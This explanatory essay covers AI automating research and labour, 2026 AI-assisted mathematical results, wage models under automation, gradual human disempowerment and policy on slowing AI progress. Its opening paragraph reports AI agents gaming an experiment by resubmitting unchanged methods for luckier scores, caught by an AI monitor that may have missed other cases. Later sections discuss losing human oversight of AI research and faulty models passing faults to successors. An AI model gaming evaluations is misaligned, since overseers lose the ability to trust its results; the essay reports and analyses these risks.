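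An AI also took over the job of checking the agents for cheating. This monitor, based on the same Claude model as the agents, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of the cheating it found produced a winning method, but the monitor may have missed other cases.

The agents were also cheaper. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip used for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, a company might choose the agents even if people's ideas were somewhat better.

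### Three mathematical results from 2026

Mathematics provides larger examples, with different amounts of human involvement. Two of them concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether these equations can "blow up", for example by producing infinite speeds.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company started the effort after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. People chose the problems and paid "millions of dollars" for the computing power. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the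 roughly 10,000 AI agents involved.

According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents reached their result in about 88 hours, after sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. Each agent sent about three messages an hour, and the group used 27 million times the average token budget in Kim and colleagues' experiments. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and verify a computer-checked version. Because a program can check a finished proof, one success is enough, even if thousands of other attempts fail. This may be why such a large group was useful here, although groups of about eight were the most efficient at building applications.

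The agents also relied on earlier human work. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach, known as forcing.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on related problems. In September they published computer-checkable proofs of blow-up for three other systems of fluid equations, according to The Next Web. On 20 November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. This result is stronger than OpenAI's, since a force of zero also counts as a smooth force. But it came about ten weeks later, and it is unclear from the description "heavily AI-assisted" who found the decisive steps.

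Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of the company's 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Other researchers later simplified the proof that such an algorithm exists, but they were explaining a discovery AI had already made.

| | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof | Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contributed | Choice of problems, direction, the earlier forcing method | Choice of problem, earlier work on related equations, some of the proof | Nothing to the core algorithm |
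| AI contributed | The proof and its formal version | Much of the proof | The core algorithm |

Credit for the first result is in dispute. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of his progress with Alpöge and adopted the method they were using. OpenAI denies having seen their work. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), it also says that Buckmaster's use of its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the choice of method was partly his and Alpöge's, and the case is weaker evidence for what AI can do without outside help. The dispute also raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work, Axios notes.

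These cases do not show whether the mathematicians improved on AI alone. The problems, models and budgets differed, and failed attempts attract much less attention. OpenAI's agents used more than half of their 300 billion tokens on other problems. For a controlled comparison, researchers would have to give the same model the same problem and budget, with and without the mathematicians.

The 3-SAT result shows that AI can make a major discovery without a human partner. A partner might still have led the model to the algorithm sooner, or to a better one. But that advantage would have to justify its cost, and AI is getting cheaper. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the tokens for the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost about $6.5 million. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the same run would cost about $25,000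 after four years.

### Whether the next intelligence explosion will include people

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Science, March 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that people will remain part of groups of AIs. They argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation. Language let people build on one another's knowledge, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members fully understood. They predict that the next step will be a society of people and AI agents in constantly changing combinations, rather than a single machine that improves itself until it surpasses everyone.

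Part of their evidence is a study in which individual models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote out their reasoning as something like a debate between different viewpoints, with questions and corrections. Encouraging this made the models more accurate. Developers had not trained them to do it, but it became more common when training rewarded only correct answers.

This supports the claim that reasoning benefits from disagreement, but one model produced all the viewpoints, so it doesn't show that the disagreement has to be between separate agents, let alone between agents and people. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that groups are not reliably better than individuals, and Kohli's suggest that even models from different companies may add little real diversity.

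The historical argument has a similar gap. Earlier societies consisted of people because nothing else could do the work. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the economy. The accounting system was more capable than the scribe, but software can now keep the accounts. Chan and colleagues describe a future that is just as social but has far fewer people, with millions of AI researchers taking over the work of human researchers.

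Evans and colleagues write that "humans remain in the loop", but their account of institutions could just as easily leave people out. They compare future groups of agents to a courtroom, which works because roles such as "judge" and "attorney" are well defined, whoever fills them. If only the role matters, an AI that performs it better could replace the person. Their stronger reason for including people is that no single intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, so people and AI systems should check one another's power. This political reason would justify keeping people in a group even if they made its work slower or less accurate.

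The evidence on whether people improve groups of AIs is mixed. Doctors improved groups of models in Zöller and colleagues' diagnosis study, as Evans and colleagues would expect, but safety researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results in Chen and colleagues' experiment. However, the doctors gave independent answers, while the safety researchers only suggested where to start. An experiment with current models could test both kinds of contribution on the same task.

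## Whether being outperformed would make people irrelevant

Suppose that groups of AIs come to do almost all work better than people do, even people who use AI. People could then become irrelevant in any of three senses:

- They add nothing to what the economy produces.
- They earn too little from work to live on.
- They decide nothing important.

Producing something, earning a wage and having influence don't always go together. A retired doctor with savings and a vote produces nothing and earns no wage, but still has some influence. Medieval serfs grew most of the food but had very little influence.

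### Comparative advantage

A person can add to output even when working alongside an AI that is better at everything. Consider an invented AI system and an office worker:

| | Reports per hour | Customer calls per hour | Reports given up for each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI could write five reports in the three minutes it spends on each call. If the person takes one of those calls instead of writing a report, the AI writes five more reports and the person writes one fewer, so total output rises by four reports. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in calls, because the person gives up fewer reports per call than the AI does.

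The example assumes that the AI has other useful work to do and that the person doesn't delay its next step or replace its right answers with wrong ones, which can lower output. Comparative advantage is therefore a reason to expect that people will have some useful work, but not that human-AI teams will beat AI alone at a given task.

Knowing that a person has a comparative advantage also tells us little about their pay. If the AI system costs $200 an hour to run, each call costs $10, so nobody has a reason to pay the person more than $10 an hour. If the running cost falls to $2, the most the person can earn is 10 cents an hour, although the comparative advantage is the same as before. Training and supervising the person might cost more than that, in which case nobody would offer the job. *From AGI to ASI* estimates how fast computing costs fall, and at that rate the drop from $200 to $2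 would take less than four years.

In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek doubts that all prices would fall as far as wages. A wage of 10 cents would be no hardship if everything else also became 100 times cheaper, but food takes a lot of energy to produce, and he expects wages to fall faster than energy prices. Even *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, which defends the optimistic view, concedes that comparative advantage does not guarantee a person enough to eat.

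Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how wages could fall that far. He starts from a standard equation in which the wage is proportional to:

A · L^(a−1) · K^b

Here A is technology, L is the number of workers, including AIs, and K is capital, such as factories and roads. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, with land accounting for the remaining 0.1. If AI multiplies the workforce by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall to 40% of their old level. If capital also grows tenfold, wages recover to 79%, and technology has to improve by 26% to return them to their old level.

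Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough for many years, but not forever, because it will reach physical limits while land and energy stay scarce. He guesses, without calculating, that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100 years. He notes that low wages need not mean poverty, because people could live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

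### Restrepo's model of full automation

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies the long run. It assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of valuable work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as literature or hospitality. Only bottleneck work has to keep increasing for the economy to keep growing. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If only people produced energy, for example, their limited numbers would hold back the rest of the economy, so it would be worth having AI produce energy as well. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because automating it would use computing power that is worth more elsewhere.

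A person's wage then cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, as with the customer calls. It stays above zero as long as computing power is scarce. But it stops rising with the economy, so labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero:

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Q is the supply of computing power, and H is the computing power it would take to replace all human work. The model shows what level wages eventually reach, but not how soon. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity he gives for all the world's computers, so computer capacity would have to double more than 16 times to match them. But AI may need far fewer operations than a brain for the same work, as a calculator does for arithmetic, and wages would then reach that level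 much sooner.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they earned less, some of them could leave, recreate the old economy without AI and produce more than they did by staying. This proof fails if the old economy also needs land or energy, because the people who left would have to outbid AI businesses for those resources. Restrepo thinks the resulting loss would be limited, since AI would help expand their supply. The proof also covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose a large part of their pay at once when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

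Restrepo's title comes from his closing observation that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he describes, "we would not be missed." *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption, so that people keep doing some physical tasks. Labour's share of income then stays above zero however much computing power there is.

### Why wages might rise before they collapse

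*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into tiny tasks and assumes that machines take over the simplest first. If human tasks have no maximum complexity, and enough of them are very complex, wages may rise forever. If there is a maximum, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

Their equation can be applied to an invented economy in which machines can do four times as much work as people, and extra work on one task is a poor substitute for another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If m is the share of tasks that machines can do, and output without machines is 1, then up to m = 80%:

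output = 1 / (m²/4 + (1−m)²)

wage = (1−m)² · output²

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first, automation raises wages, because machines do more of the tasks while human work remains scarce. Wages later fall as too many people crowd into the few tasks left. If machines have four times the capacity of people, wages reach their lowest point when 80% of tasks are automated. From then on, some people have to compete with machines directly, and everyone earns what a machine would earn for the same work. Adding machines postpones the fall, so with nine times the capacity of people, wages would reach their lowest point at 90%. But once machines can do every task, adding more of them no longer raises wages.

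In this example, the wage ends where it began, which helps reconcile the collapse with Restrepo's proof. He compares full automation with an economy in which computers do no work. Workers today already benefit from much automation, so their experience would be closer to the fall from the peak.

The table also shows why a falling labour share is a poor warning sign. Between 40% and 60% automation, labour's share drops by 26 percentage points while the wage rises. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that real economies are still in a similar phase, where more automation would raise average wages but could lower them in some sectors.

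*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the period to 2030. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Wages in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, are 11.5% lower than without AI, while other wages are 34% higher. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Because GDP is 1.32 times as large, that 45% equals about 59% of GDP without AI. Total labour income would therefore be about the same as without AI, and almost all the gain would go to owners of capital.

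The Anthropic Institute published these scenarios. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them and leave out rapid progress in robotics, which could remove the advantage electricians and builders have over office workers.

### Work that people want a person to do

Some customers may want a person even when a machine does the job equally well. People value a concert partly because the musicians are human. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do everything.

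Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows how even a mild preference of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose a person's satisfaction is:

10 · (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount machines provide, and L is the amount people provide, such as concerts. Machine goods matter ten times as much as what people provide, but the benefit of extra ones fades quickly. Suppose L stays at 1. Labour receives 9% of spending when K is 1 and 52% when K is 5. When K reaches 10, labour receives 99%, because machine-made goods are then so plentiful that they cost almost nothing.

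Forethought nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero in the long run, because human services will compete with other things for people's money and time. Land and natural beaches will stay scarce too. Countries and companies will keep spending on weapons, cybersecurity and lawsuits to outdo their rivals, and people may never stop wanting to buy extra years of life. Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who spends an hour at a human concert gives up an hour of machine-made entertainment that may be far better in every way except having human performers.

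Restrepo questions the preference for a human touch, arguing that few parents would keep a sick child away from a much better AI doctor because it lacked one. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for sport or friendship. Even where people do prefer humans, *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that there may not be enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one. A few famous performers could earn most of the money.

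### How people could lose influence over institutions

Property and votes might let people keep control without working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this control would be weaker than it looks. People influence institutions openly by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. Institutions also serve people because they need people's work and money. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives it a reason to educate its citizens and limits how badly it can treat them. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies sell.

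If AI takes over this work, that dependence ends. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. Chan and colleagues add that automating important state functions would reduce how much human cooperation anyone needs to seize power. Companies that keep people in charge may lose to faster ones that don't, and the winners can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. All of this can happen without any AI rebelling, and each step may look sensible to the people taking it.

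Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay wealthy but control less and less of the economy. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes the feedback that makes people weaker but leaves out the strikes, political movements and conflicts that could slow or reverse the process. He argues that expectations could change the outcome, as they do in a bank run, and that fear of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the AI exists. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but think that economic pressure would weaken it. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages, when people could still use their power to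 pass laws that protect them later.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that reliably served them might give them more control over the results. Human owners would still receive the income from AI, which could leave a few people with enormous power but would not disempower humanity as a whole.

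Much of this dispute is about whether people would be safe if each had a loyal AI to represent them. A commenter quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks this would deal with the problem fairly directly, but believes Kulveit and colleagues disagree. Shareholders already profit from companies whose work they don't follow, because courts enforce their rights. A loyal AI could likewise manage a person's property and vote, but only if those rights remained in force once nobody needed the people who held them.

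Retired people keep the vote and receive pensions without working, which is an encouraging precedent. But workers support them partly because they expect to retire themselves, and AI systems would have no such reason. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* adds that the argument depends on how well institutions serve people now. If institutions already serve people badly, people have less influence to lose, but also less to resist with.

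### Losing the ability to oversee AI research

People could lose influence over AI research before they lose it elsewhere. Chan and colleagues warn that people will lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults, and restoring one would not restore the other. A law could restore the opportunity by requiring a human signature on every important experiment, but someone who had not run an experiment for years might not know what to look for.

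Human expertise could start to disappear before AI is good enough to replace it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make unnecessary. A student who believes that AI will do all research in five years has little reason to spend six years learning to do it. Companies could slow this loss by having some researchers regularly work without AI, much as airline pilots practise handling failures in a simulator, but they would have to pay for the slower work.

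AI could also oversee AI, but Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A missed fault may do lasting damage, because a faulty model can help build its successor and pass the fault on. Several generations of models might have the fault before people notice it.

### Reasons to keep people in charge even when they lower performance

Even if an AI judge made fewer mistakes than any human judge, a country might still want human judges, because citizens can hold them responsible and change the laws that govern them. A person who goes to prison may also have a reasonable claim to be judged by somebody who answers to the public. These reasons concern authority and would still apply if the human judge were slightly less accurate.

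*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that humans "will indeed be missed". It lists four roles for them, which are deciding what AI should aim for, verifying its work, accepting liability and giving the results meaning. Verification is the least secure of these, because AI can increasingly do it too. Liability is more secure, because people care whether a court fines or imprisons them. But it is unfair to blame someone who had neither the time to examine a decision nor the power to refuse it. A person who only signs what an AI has decided may appear accountable but provides little real accountability.

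The best reason to keep people involved is to choose the goals. No test of accuracy can show whether a country should use its computing power to cure diseases or to build weapons. An AI might predict the results of each choice better than any person, but the people who have to live with the results still have a claim to choose.

How much such involvement slows research depends on how often people have to decide. Suppose AI can finish a research project in five days. If a committee spends one day deciding whether the project is worthwhile, the project takes six days and output falls by a sixth. If the committee also has to approve each of 20 experiments, at half a day each, the project takes 16 days and output falls by more than two-thirds. By Amdahl's law, even the single decision reduces output by a larger share as AI gets faster. If AI needed only an hour for the project, the committee's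 day would take up most of the time. People could limit the delay by making one decision cover many projects, but they might then miss a dangerous change in one of them.

### Limits on automated research and the cost of delay

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion before it starts, because normal policymaking would be too slow once it had started. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, and letting independent auditors test models before companies use them internally. Governments could also make further automation conditional on adequate safety measures, or limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Countries would need ways to verify that rivals were keeping to any agreement.

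Some critics object to the goal of full autonomy. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that it was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He worries that research will speed up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is calmer, noting in the same article that researchers have used models to help build their successors for years, with minor improvements and no great creative leaps. But people still did most of the research during those years, so this record is weak evidence about full autonomy.

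Delay has drawbacks too. Chan and colleagues say an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. They also warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. Korinek and Suh find that slower automation could bring workers large gains, but that a growing share of output would be lost. In his lecture, Korinek describes the main economic problem as weighing the chance of disaster against abundance and longer lives. He objects that a handful of executives now make this choice for everyone, although they would receive much of the benefit and everyone would share the losses.

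About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, and that delaying it by a year would lose one year of that benefit. Counting only the lives of people alive now, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be about 0.075 points.

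Those numbers are small, but a delay does not by itself reduce the risk. A delay would help if researchers used the year to learn how to oversee AI, or if governments used it to protect people's rights and incomes. It could increase the risk if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, so Chan and colleagues want ways to verify compliance before anyone needs them.
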